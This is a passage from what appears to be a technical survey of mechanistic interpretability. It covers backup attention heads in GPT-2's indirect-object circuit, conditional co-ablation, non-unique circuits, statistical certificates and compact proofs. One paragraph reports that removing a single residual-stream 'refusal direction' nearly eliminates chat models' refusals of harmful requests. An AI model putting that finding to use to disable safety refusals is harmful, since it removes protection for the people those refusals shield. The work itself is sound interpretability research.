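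Groups of heads also interact. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact, since replacing their outputs alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit heads' outputs have already been replaced, the other heads push the model toward the wrong name, and replacing their outputs too raised the logit difference by 1.08. As a group, they therefore do the opposite of what a backup does, though some of them could still be backups whose contributions the others outweigh.

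### Conditional co-ablation

These results suggest testing each candidate after removing the components that normally do the work. Gong and colleagues turned this idea into a method called conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers. Let z_K be the model's logits after ablating a set of components K, with z_∅ for the intact model. For each candidate u outside S, the method measures two changes:

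- with S present: δ_u = z_∅ − z_{u}
- with S removed: δ_{u|S} = z_S − z_{S∪{u}}

The candidate's score is the growth in the size of its effect:

score(u) = E(δ_{u|S}) − E(δ_u).

Here E is the variance of the changes across all the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change, and changes to likely tokens count most. The researcher does not have to specify the right answer.

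The toy network has only one score, so E can be its squared change. With s = 1 and S = {A}, B gets 3² − 0² = 9, because removing B lowers the score from 3 to 0 if A is already gone and changes nothing in the intact network. A useless head that always writes 0 would get 0. The method treats the two heads symmetrically, so A gets 9 if the researcher names B as the primary set. It identifies components that can stand in for each other, but the researcher has to know which one is primary.

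#### Why the removal is necessary

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible without it. Consider two heads, b and n, that both write 1 in the intact model. The logits are a fixed part plus

[q + (1 − q)·b]·w,

where w is the direction of the answer and q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone. Nothing reads n. While q = 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 whatever b writes, so ablating b has no effect and the derivative with respect to b is 0. The same is true of n. Once q = 0, the answer depends entirely on b. No score calculated from a head's activation, derivative and individual ablation effect in the intact model can tell the two heads apart.

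The proof covers only those three measurements, so it doesn't rule out finding a backup by reading the weights or by looking at where a head attends. In the IOI task, ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name separates the documented backups from other heads very well, without any ablation. This ranking works because researchers already know how a name mover behaves.

A second result shows what the method measures. The interaction between two components is the damage from removing both, minus the damage from removing each one separately:

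I_{u,v} = δ_{u,v} − δ_u − δ_v.

Interactions among three or more components are defined in the same way, as whatever the smaller groups leave unexplained. The change in a candidate's effect is then exactly the sum of its interactions with every nonempty subset R of the primary set:

δ_{u|S} − δ_u = Σ_R I_{R∪{u}}.

With three name movers, this sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. The method obtains the total without measuring any term separately. In GPT-2 small, it takes 283 evaluations, compared with 567 for the pairs alone. But positive and negative interactions can cancel in the total, so a candidate with strong interactions may get a low score.

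#### How well it finds the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads that remain after setting aside the name movers. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. They then added each method's top eight heads to a circuit without backups, and compared how the circuit and the model responded to losing the name movers. The last column shows the remaining gap in logits:

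| Ranking | ROC-AUC | Gap after adding the top eight |
|---|---|---|
| No heads added | – | 0.47 |
| Random heads | – | 0.50 |
| AtP*, the best gradient-based estimate on the intact model | 0.665 | 0.31 |
| Effect after the removal, without subtracting the earlier effect | 0.758 | 0.18 |
| Tendency to be active along with the name movers in the intact model | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.24 |
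| The eight documented backups | – | 0.30 |

Holding normalization fixed raised the method's ROC-AUC to 0.983, mainly by reducing the apparent growth of other heads. The result also depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at a similar depth to the name movers whose removal disturbed the model about as much. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the ROC-AUC averaged about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

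When only 8 of 141 candidates are correct, a method can have a high ROC-AUC and still produce a mediocre shortlist. This method's top eight include four documented backups, and its top twenty include about six. Some of the apparent mistakes may be real backups that Wang and colleagues' cutoff excluded. The method may also miss some documented backups because, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues' findings suggest, they hardly respond to losing the name movers.

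The labels also favor methods that remove the name movers, because Wang and colleagues found the backups that way. Ranking heads by the change in their direct effect, which is close to the original procedure, scores even higher, at 0.971. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing any heads. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model, and found five, three of them documented backups. Conditional co-ablation separated these five from the rest with a ROC-AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for individual ablation. This is better evidence that the method detects backups rather than reproducing the original labeling procedure.

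The gap in the last column of the table is weaker evidence. The simpler score that skips the subtraction narrows the gap more, to 0.18, even though its top eight heads include only one documented backup. It picks heads with large effects after the removal, whether or not those effects are new. The gap also concerns only the removal of the name movers, so it provides no evidence about the unusual mixtures of heads that exposed the original circuit's worst failures.

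Gong and colleagues also removed each method's top eight heads along with the name movers, and compared the outcome with removing the documented backups. The model's preference for the right name differed by an average of 0.99 logits for the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation and 1.24 for random heads. A difference of 0.99 is large for a model that normally prefers the right name by 2.57 logits, though they describe it as a close match.

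#### Beyond the IOI task

No other circuit has a documented list of backups, so tests elsewhere have to use indirect measures. Gong and colleagues froze heads one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the repair, using four kinds of primary set with three prompt formats each. The method's scores agreed weakly with this measure in 11 of the 12 cases, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

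They also took eight other models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B, and removed the main induction heads and ten more heads that the method had picked. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads, by a factor of 6.7 when averaged over model families. The factor for AtP*, which never removes the primary set, was 6.9. The method's large advantage over gradient methods on the IOI task has therefore not yet appeared in other models.

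### What a search cannot rule out

Conditional co-ablation needs a primary set, and Gong and colleagues treat finding one as a separate problem. The set need not be complete, since the ROC-AUC was still 0.94 with only one of the three name movers. However, adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered it to 0.74, and using the S-inhibition heads instead of the name movers gave 0.69. The method therefore suits a developer who already has a good partial account of a behavior, and offers little help if nobody has found the circuit.

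A second backup can also hide the first. Add a head C to the toy network, in a layer after B, that makes up whatever A and B leave missing:

c = 3·max(0, s − (a + b)/3).

Again take s = 1. If the researcher removes only A, B supplies the 3. If they remove A and B, C supplies it, and if they remove A and C, B still does. The network's score is 3 in every case, so the search with S = {A} gives both backups a score of 0. The network's score falls to 0 only when all three heads are removed. The researcher could repeat the search with a larger primary set, and S = {A, B} would reveal C, but after the first round they have no reason to add B.

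Measuring direct effects would help here. B's output rises from 0 to 3 when A is removed, even though the total score stays the same, and C's output rises in the same way once B is removed too. A researcher could follow these changes to find the backups one after another. But this works only for components that write the answer themselves, so it would miss a backup for a head that affects the answer through other heads. Ahmad and colleagues point out that researchers found the known compensating components by ablating first and then sorting by what changed, with a measure that becomes less reliable farther from the output. They think this is why all those components are in late layers. The lack of known backups in early layers is therefore poor evidence that none exist.

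Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to account for the interactions, and that such a search is impractical for the models people care about. Even a full search would cover only the prompts and replacement values that the researcher tried. A single backup refutes the claim that a circuit is necessary, but a search that finds no backup does not prove the claim. A proof must show that the removed set overlaps every sufficient circuit, which is the condition that Hadad and colleagues identified.

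## Testing whether the named circuit is the only one

When two different circuits both reproduce a behavior, the model may contain two mechanisms, or the researcher may have found two descriptions of one. The named circuit is not unique in either case, but only separate mechanisms can keep the behavior going after a developer deletes it. Some variations on the toy network, all with s = 1, show the difference:

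| Situation | Example | Smallest circuits that pass alone | Result of deleting one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel paths, both active | A and B each write 3s, and the score is the larger output | {A}, {B} | Score stays at 3 |
| Dormant backup | A writes 3s, and B writes whatever A leaves missing | {A}, {B} | Score stays at 3 |
| One mechanism, several descriptions | P, Q and R each add 1.5s, and any score above 2.5 counts as success | {P, Q}, {P, R}, {Q, R} | Score falls to 1.5, a failure |

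Deleting A gives the same result whether B is a parallel path or a dormant backup. B's output in the intact network distinguishes the two cases, because it is 3 for a parallel path and 0 for a backup. Among heads P, Q and R, any two form a circuit that passes the test, so none of the three circuits is unique. But deleting any of these circuits leaves only one head, and the behavior fails. Finding a second circuit is therefore not by itself evidence of a backup.

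### Small networks in which every circuit can be checked

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics to describe an explanation that is the only one to meet a given set of standards. They trained small multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons can learn XOR perfectly and is small enough for a computer to check every candidate circuit.

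One study tested the two usual ways of explaining a network, one of which is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterward. With this method, many different circuits had zero error, meaning they agreed with the network on every input. An interpretation maps the activations of a circuit's neurons to the 0s and 1s of an algorithm. It is consistent if running the network and then translating the activations gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. Many circuits had several consistent interpretations.

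A network with two neurons can be described by two different algorithms. Its neurons are p = x₁ + x₂ and q = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is p − 2q, which equals XOR for binary inputs. If p > 0.5 stands for 1, then p computes OR, q computes AND, and the output is "p and not q". If p > 0.5 stands for 0 instead, then p computes NOR, q still computes AND, and the output is "neither p nor q". Both algorithms describe the neurons correctly on every input.

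The other approach starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that implement it. In an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces the activations of a group of neurons with their activations on another input, then checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms for XOR, and each correctly predicted the result of every swap at several places in the network.

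More data would not settle these cases, because XOR has only four possible inputs and the explanations already had perfect scores. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that predicts or controls the network may be enough for many purposes.

### Different circuits for the same copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten other random words, and the first five again, then has to produce the target. The experiment changed only how common the words were in the training data. For each model, a search ran three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, deleting connections one at a time as long as the model's output hardly changed. This gave 15 circuits per model, 75 in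 total.

Circuits from the same model often differed. The overlap between two circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either) averaged 0.37 to 0.76 when the circuits came from different frequency bands, depending on the model. The average was hardly higher for two runs on the same band, at 0.39 to 0.80. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 percent of connections appeared in all three runs on a band. Even so, a circuit from one run was 99.0 to 101.7 percent as accurate on another run's data as on its own.

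To test whether the differences had any function, the experiment started with the core of connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. Connections specialized for one band, such as rare words, should help mainly on that band, but the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the band they came from. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover 99 percent of what the core lacked.

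A control experiment checked that this procedure could detect a real difference. Small transformers learned to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorized pair, depending on a cue. The circuits for these two routes had an overlap of only 0.21, and adding the connections specific to one route did not help with the other. On a second natural-language task, subject-verb agreement, the Pythia circuits again differed in structure but transferred well.

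The study attributes the variety to noise in the search and to several equally good small circuits. It leaves open whether the models also contain independent pathways, which would require removing several circuits together. Another of its results is evidence against a complete backup. Replacing the signals on a circuit's connections with those from a corrupted prompt, while leaving the rest of the model intact, reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44 percent for the others. If a complete second mechanism had existed outside the circuit, the model should still have copied some of the words. These circuits therefore resemble the pairs from P, Q and R, which are necessary but not unique.

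The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable, though. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1 percent accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 71.7 percent accurate on rarer ones. Accuracy also depended on which connections the test kept. It was between 0.51 and 0.99 when the test kept every outgoing connection of any component in the common core, but between 0.12 and 0.62 when it kept only the listed connections. Tests that keep whole heads, like those on the IOI circuit, can therefore make a circuit's listed connections look more complete than they are.

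### Every subset of a group of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested a more specific kind of claim, that changing a certain group of neurons changes the model's answer. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The right answer is Scar, but the model first has to identify Simba. For each such question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question, here who the main character is. The answer counted as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

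| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Changing twelve random neurons never flipped an answer, so the choice of neurons matters. But changing only part of the chosen group is usually enough to flip the answer, and often no single neuron in the group is essential.

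This does not mean that the model has two mechanisms for finding Scar. The subsets are different ways to change the answer, and they all come from one group of 12. Their effects also mostly add up. A sum of single-neuron effects, scaled down slightly, explained 84 to 90 percent of the variation between subsets. With additive effects, whether a subset works depends on how far the model is from changing its mind, as with the threshold of 2.5 for P, Q and R. The data fit this. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. (Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results.)

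A separate experiment on capital cities shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying the answer. Setting 12 neurons of Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. For 8 of the 10 questions, non-overlapping subsets of the 12 each produced at least half of this effect. But replacing the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The group supplied a constant that the model relied on, with no sign of information about any particular city. A search for alternatives to such a group would not find other mechanisms for recalling capitals.

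*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which Yavuz cites, provides stronger evidence of redundancy. It describes a circuit that is extremely sparse yet has no indispensable connection.

### How the analyst's choices change the circuit

A different problem arises when two researchers study the same behavior in the same model with different but reasonable settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The settings included the search method, the kind of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the score and the size cutoff, and every option came from published software. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers were mainly responsible and whether the circuit was small or widely distributed, for use in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires.

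Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the selection rule. Two of these chosen at random led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 percent) was that the behavior is in early layers, and the second most common (28.5 percent) was that it is in late layers. The choice of score had the most influence, but fixing it reduced disagreement only to 59.4 percent.

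Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked only which layers were responsible, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1 percent. Random circuits of matching size disagreed 38.2 percent of the time, so the searches find some real structure. But a claim based on one search still depends a good deal on its settings.

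Mahale and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* disagree about whether alternative circuits are interchangeable. Mahale compared which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of prompts, which is close to the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not different descriptions of one mechanism.

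That conclusion is stronger than the data support. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. At the low end, accuracy was about 51 percent, close to guessing between the two names. Circuits that perform near chance will give unrelated results however the model does the task, so they can't show that it has several ways of doing it.

The evidence for interchangeability also has a gap, because the circuits agreed about as often as they would if their errors were unrelated. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 percent of examples, and the circuits were right 88 to 96 percent of the time on average. Two circuits that are each right 90 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of examples. Over the full range of accuracies, unrelated errors would give about 79 to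 92 percent agreement.

Both sets of results are consistent with circuits that have similar average accuracy but fail on different inputs. Even Mahale's most accurate group of circuits, at 95 percent, had a kappa below 0.05. One circuit could probably replace another for someone who needs only a certain average score, but not for someone who needs correct behavior on every input in a set.

### What a finite experiment can certify

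The studies so far report experimental results, but a guarantee also needs a limit on how often the experiment would support a false claim. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out when such a limit is possible and how many trials it requires.

Let θ be the true mechanism. In each trial the experimenter chooses an action a, such as replacing a head's output and recording the answer, and the result follows a probability distribution P_θᵃ. A certificate is a rule for when to stop and assert the claim. Its error level α is the highest probability with which it asserts the claim when the claim is false, whatever the true mechanism and however long the experiment runs. What it costs depends on the information distance

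D*(θ) = max_w min_θ′ Σₐ wₐ · KL(P_θᵃ ‖ P_θ′ᵃ).

Here θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false, and wₐ is the share of trials spent on action a. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that one trial gives against θ′ when θ is true. The minimum picks the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum picks the best way to divide the trials. (Strictly, the minimum also includes alternatives that a false mechanism can come arbitrarily close to.)

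He and colleagues prove two main results:

- If D* = 0, no certificate can assert the claim with a probability above α, even if the claim is true and the number of trials is unlimited.
- If D* > 0, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average.

The logarithm is natural, so the minimum is about 3.0/D* at the usual 5 percent error level. As α gets smaller, an experimenter can get arbitrarily close to the minimum without knowing anything about the mechanism in advance.

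In the toy network, the claim that head A has no backup is true if the other head always writes 0, and false if the other head is the real backup B. As long as the experimenter only runs the intact network, both versions give the same score, the same output from A and a 0 from the other head. The distance between them is therefore zero, and the experimenter can't tell them apart with any number of runs. If the experimenter also sets A's output to 0, one trial with s = 1 is enough, because the score is 3 with the backup and 0 without it.

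Removing A would still not certify that A is the only sufficient circuit. In the earlier six-node network, removing the first node left a rival pair whose effect the other nodes cancelled. The distance for a uniqueness claim stays at zero until the experiment also disables whatever hides such a rival. A certificate can therefore cover only the backups and rival circuits that the chosen interventions can reveal.

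### One witness or every rival

He and colleagues apply the theory to circuit size. They run the model on one prompt, but replace the outputs of a set S of heads with those heads' outputs on a donor prompt that has a different answer. The swap succeeds if the model then prefers the donor's answer. Let μ_S be the probability of success and τ a threshold, say 0.9. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set with μ_S above τ.

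The claim "some set of at most k heads suffices" is true as soon as one set passes, so the experimenter can spend nearly all the trials on the best candidate. Its distance is

D* = kl(μ_S, τ) for the best set S, where kl(p, τ) = p·log(p/τ) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − τ)).

If the best set succeeds 95 percent of the time and τ is 0.9, then D* is 0.0167 and the minimum is about 180 swaps. If the set succeeds 91 percent of the time, the minimum is about 5,200. This minimum grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap between the success rate and the threshold.

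The claim "no set on this list suffices" is false if even one rival passes, so the experimenter has to test all of them. The distance becomes

D* = 1 / Σ_S [1/kl(μ_S, τ)],

which means that the minimum cost is the sum of the costs of ruling out each rival. If every rival succeeds half the time, each takes about six swaps, so ruling out all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small takes about 60,000. A single rival with a success rate of 89 percent would add another 5,500.

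A longer list of rivals doesn't require a stricter error level. If the claim is false, at least one rival truly passes, and the certificate is wrong only if it rules out that rival, which has probability at most α. The obstacle is the number of swaps, because full uniqueness would require ruling out every rival among all subsets of heads.

If adding heads to a working set never broke it, the experimenter could test everything outside the named circuit as one set, and a failure would rule out all its subsets. That assumption is unsafe because some heads, such as the negative name movers, work against the answer. Checking that the behavior fails after one particular removal takes much less computation, since it involves a single success rate, but it supports only a claim of necessity.

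Certificates also avoid an error that is easy to make when reading the answer directly off a sample. To test this, He and colleagues used claims that were false by half a percentage point. Evaluating every candidate on the same 100 prompts and trusting the best result supported the false claim 38 percent of the time, and using 2,000 prompts still supported it 16 percent of the time. In 3,600 attempts on the language models, they never issued a certificate for such a claim.

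### Certified circuit sizes for IOI and other tasks

For IOI, He and colleagues computed exact success rates on 2,048 pairs of prompts that differed only in which name was repeated. In GPT-2 small, they swapped head outputs at the last token only, testing each head individually, every pair of heads, and every subset of the 14 most influential heads. They then repeated this on five models with the same architecture that differed from each other only in their random seeds.

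GPT-2 small needs three heads at a threshold of 0.9. No single head succeeds more than 7.3 percent of the time, and no pair more than 46.6 percent. Heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together succeed 90.5 percent of the time, and no other set of three among the 14 heads passes. Each of the five seed models needs two heads, and exactly one of its 10,296 pairs passes. All six models choose the right name at least 98.9 percent of the time, so accuracy does not show how many heads are involved.

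These are unusually strong results about uniqueness, but they concern only the smallest set at one threshold. Larger sets also pass, and the size of the smallest set changes with the threshold. At 0.95, the seed models need two or three heads. One of them needed two, then three, then two again during the second half of its training, while its accuracy stayed above 97 percent. GPT-2 small's three heads pass the 0.9 threshold so narrowly that certifying them took a median of 93,916 swaps, compared with 391 for the seed model whose pair succeeds 97.5 percent of the time.

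The three GPT-2 small heads are all S-inhibition heads, so swapping their outputs probably redirects both the name movers and some of their backups. Swapping the name movers' outputs instead would leave the backups able to copy the original name.

He and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters on IOI, recalling capital cities, and multiple-choice questions. Before the first trial, they wrote down each claim and how many swaps they expected it to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims that at most k heads suffice, using between 32 and 45,329 swaps for each. In the three failures, the threshold was 0.98 and the best set's success rate was about 0.98, too close to settle within 200,000 swaps. They also certified all 118 claims that no single head, or no pair, suffices. Ruling out every pair in one model took between 110,000 and 330,000 swaps.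 Recalling capitals takes exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and exactly three in the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters.

None of these claims is about whether a circuit has a backup. The experiments replace the heads' outputs with a signal for another answer, and never test whether the model can still give the original answer without those heads. A backup can still change the measured size. In the toy network, swapping A alone succeeds only half the time, because B restores the score when A's output drops from 3 to 0. Swapping A and B together always succeeds, so the certified size would be two. That size would be correct, but a reader could not tell from it that one of the two heads normally does nothing.

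A separate set of certificates, on refusal, comes closer to testing for backups. Many chat models use a single direction in the residual stream to refuse harmful requests. He and colleagues certified that each of five models has such a direction whose removal at every layer and position leaves the model refusing fewer than 10 percent of harmful requests. This took 120 to 200 trials per model. Refusal rates fell from 65 to 91 percent before removal to at most 1.4 percent after it, so no other route restored refusal on most of the requests tested. Removing the direction also blocks any backup that writes along it. The test counted a response as a refusal only if one of 23 phrases appeared in its first 12 tokens, so it would have missed refusals that came later or were worded differently.

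Rare exceptions are harder to exclude. An experimenter would need about three million trials to certify that a backup route operates on fewer than one prompt in a million, even if it never operated in any of them. No number of sampled prompts can certify that the route never operates, because a rate just above zero would produce almost the same data. A proof that covers a whole region of inputs, as Hadad and colleagues' does, does not depend on sampling.

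## Proving a bound that covers everything outside the circuit

A proof can allow for every value that the part of the network outside the named circuit might produce, even if no one knows what that part does. The proof then doesn't have to establish that the named circuit is the only one. Researchers have tried this in two ways. Compact proofs use an explanation of a network to shorten a proof about how well the whole network performs. Verified circuits come with a proof that they match the network throughout a continuous range of inputs.

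### Assuming the worst about the unexplained parts

An ordinary ablation sets the unexplained components to a convenient value, such as their average, and measures how the model performs. Gross and colleagues describe their compact proofs as pessimal ablation, in which the prover sets those components to whichever values hurt performance most. If the model still answers correctly with these values, it must also answer correctly with the components' actual values.

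Suppose a prover studying the toy network knows that head A writes 3s, but knows only that head B's output lies between −1 and 1. The worst case is −1, so the score is at least 3s − 1. This bound is valid without any claim about what B is for, but it is 1 lower than the earlier bound of 3s, which the prover could restore by reading B's formula. Until the prover does that, a helpful backup weakens the bound as much as a harmful component of the same size.

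Gross and colleagues tried this on Max-of-K, a task in which a small transformer outputs the largest of K numbers. Their models have one layer with a single attention head, and no MLP or normalization. In the main experiments, the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible sequences. They trained 151 models from different random seeds, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

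The models all work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers also has a small effect, as does a direct path from the last number to the output that bypasses the head.

| Proof | Cases it checks | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
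| Cubic | Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | Combinations of two numbers, with the worst case for the rest | 2²¹ | 0.702 |

The cubic proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. To cover the sequence 5, 40, 12, 7, it checks simpler sequences with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number, such as 5, 40, 5, 7 and 12, 40, 12, 7. If the model gets all the simpler sequences right, it must get the original right too. The proof also assumes the worst-case order of the numbers. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower.

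The sub-cubic proof reduces computation by another factor of 16 because it no longer pairs every largest number with every last number. Instead, it assumes the most harmful effect that any last number could have through the direct path for every sequence, although most sequences end in a different number. The models are as accurate as before, but the proven bound falls to 0.702 because the proof has to allow for combinations that never occur.

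Max-of-K models can't show how backups affect a proof because they have no later component that could respond to the loss of the head. In larger networks, later components respond to earlier ones, which creates a separate difficulty.

### How compensation loosens a bound

Suppose again that an early component writes P and a later component writes N = −0.7P, which cancels 70 percent of P. If P lies between 1 and 3, the sum P + N = 0.3P lies between 0.3 and 0.9, so it is always positive.

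A prover who bounds the two components separately finds that P lies in [1, 3] and N in [−2.1, −0.7]. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends gives [−1.1, 2.3]. The range is now almost six times as wide, and the prover can no longer show that the sum is positive. The lower end pairs the weakest P with the strongest N, which cannot occur together.

The error grows with depth. Suppose each layer removes 20 percent of what it receives, which is within the range that *Closed Gates Leak* measured. If the prover treats the removed part as independent of the rest, each layer multiplies the calculated range of values by 1.2, while the true range is multiplied by 0.8. After ten layers the calculated range is about 58 times too wide, even though every step was sound.

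Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured this kind of growth as a side effect of splitting a verifier's work between two graphics processors. To split the work, they replaced some of the verifier's intermediate calculations with separate intervals, which shifted the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one. The bounds remained valid, but the wider ones were useless.

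A better method, CROWN, bounds each output by linear functions of the original input instead of by fixed numbers. It would preserve the dependence of P and N on the same quantity and give exactly 0.3P. In the toy network, it also preserves the relation a = 3s, which shows that the idle backup B always writes 0. With s anywhere between 0 and 1, separate intervals would only show that B's output is between 0 and 3.

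Gross and colleagues use a related device, which they call the mean+diff trick. Suppose N doesn't follow P exactly, and N = −0.7P + e, where e is an unexplained remainder between −0.1 and 0.1. Bounding P and N separately gives [−1.2, 2.4]. The trick moves N's average response, −0.7P, into the same term as P before taking the worst case:

P + N = (P − 0.7P) + e, which lies in [0.2, 1.0].

If a proof handles the average behavior separately, the worst case applies only to departures from that average. In the Max-of-K models, this separation raised the sub-cubic bound from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation. For a network that compensates, a prover therefore needs to know the later components' average response and a limit on how far they can depart from it.

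Both methods work well when the response is close to linear. Attention is harder to bound because its scores are products of two quantities that can both vary. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) notes that linear bounds on these products can cause false alarms, where the calculated range violates a property that the network satisfies. Combining two linear bounds gives a tighter result, but carrying such combinations through every operation takes exponentially more time and isn't feasible for large transformers. Backup name movers respond through attention, so their responses are harder to bound.

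The errors may also have no pattern that a proof can use. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores, each error was small, and the errors mostly did not accumulate in the real model. They could not explain why, so their proof was based on the assumption that the errors reinforced each other. This made the error bound orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy bound worthless. They call this problem compounding structureless noise, and suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small.

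### Compact proofs after Max-of-K

Later work extended compact proofs to networks with MLP layers. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 small networks to combine two reorderings of five objects. There are 120 such reorderings, so a network has 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the proposed explanation exactly.
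2. Find the smallest lead that the right answer has in the idealized network.
3. Find the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs on which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

The third step covers everything outside the explanation. The difference has to be small, but the prover doesn't have to say whether it comes from noise, a backup or a second algorithm.

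The proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the failures were networks that did not fit the explanation. Among the 55 networks without an identified mismatch, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7 percent. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run the network on every input.

Wu and colleagues also built a proof from an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, and it guaranteed 0 percent for every network. They do not treat this as strong evidence against that explanation, because their bound may have been looser than necessary. But they also repeated the ablation-style experiments that had supported the explanation, using a network for which it couldn't be true, and the results still favored it. In this case, it was easier to get favorable experimental results for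 a wrong explanation than to get a good bound from one.

In Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, the network contains real compensation. It adds two numbers a and b and gives the remainder after division by 59. For each of a few frequencies k, the score it gives to a candidate answer c is roughly

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)).

The second factor is largest for the right answer. The first doesn't depend on c and is close to zero when k(a − b) is close to π, so on those inputs this frequency does little to separate the right answer from the others. Yip and colleagues found that the network also uses a secondary frequency, twice the main one, to make up for this. The network does this in ordinary use, so a tight bound on the whole network would have to include it.

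Their own bound concerns the MLP layer. They showed that its neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve, and they used the weights to bound the error of that approximation. Computing the bound takes time proportional to the number of parameters and doesn't require running the model on all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

All these proofs required someone to work out the mechanism by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to get a proof from a crosscoder instead. A crosscoder is a separate network, trained to describe the activations in every layer using one shared list of features. The proof follows the error of this description from layer to layer:

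error after layer l ≤ Kₗ · (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l.

Kₗ is a limit on how much the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If Kₗ is 3 in each of four layers, an initial error of 0.1 can contribute as much as 8.1 to the final error. Part of the new error comes from features that interact inside the same neuron, because the simplest version of the proof includes only the strongest one.

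The study applied the method to TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The error bound was informative for a single MLP layer, but too large to be useful for the full model. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions helped, raising the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 percent while the crosscoder described the model almost as well as before. The study is the closest that compact proofs have come to an ordinary language model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still rate compact proofs as a promising way to judge explanations, because they take into account many qualities of a good explanation.

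### Checking a circuit against the whole network

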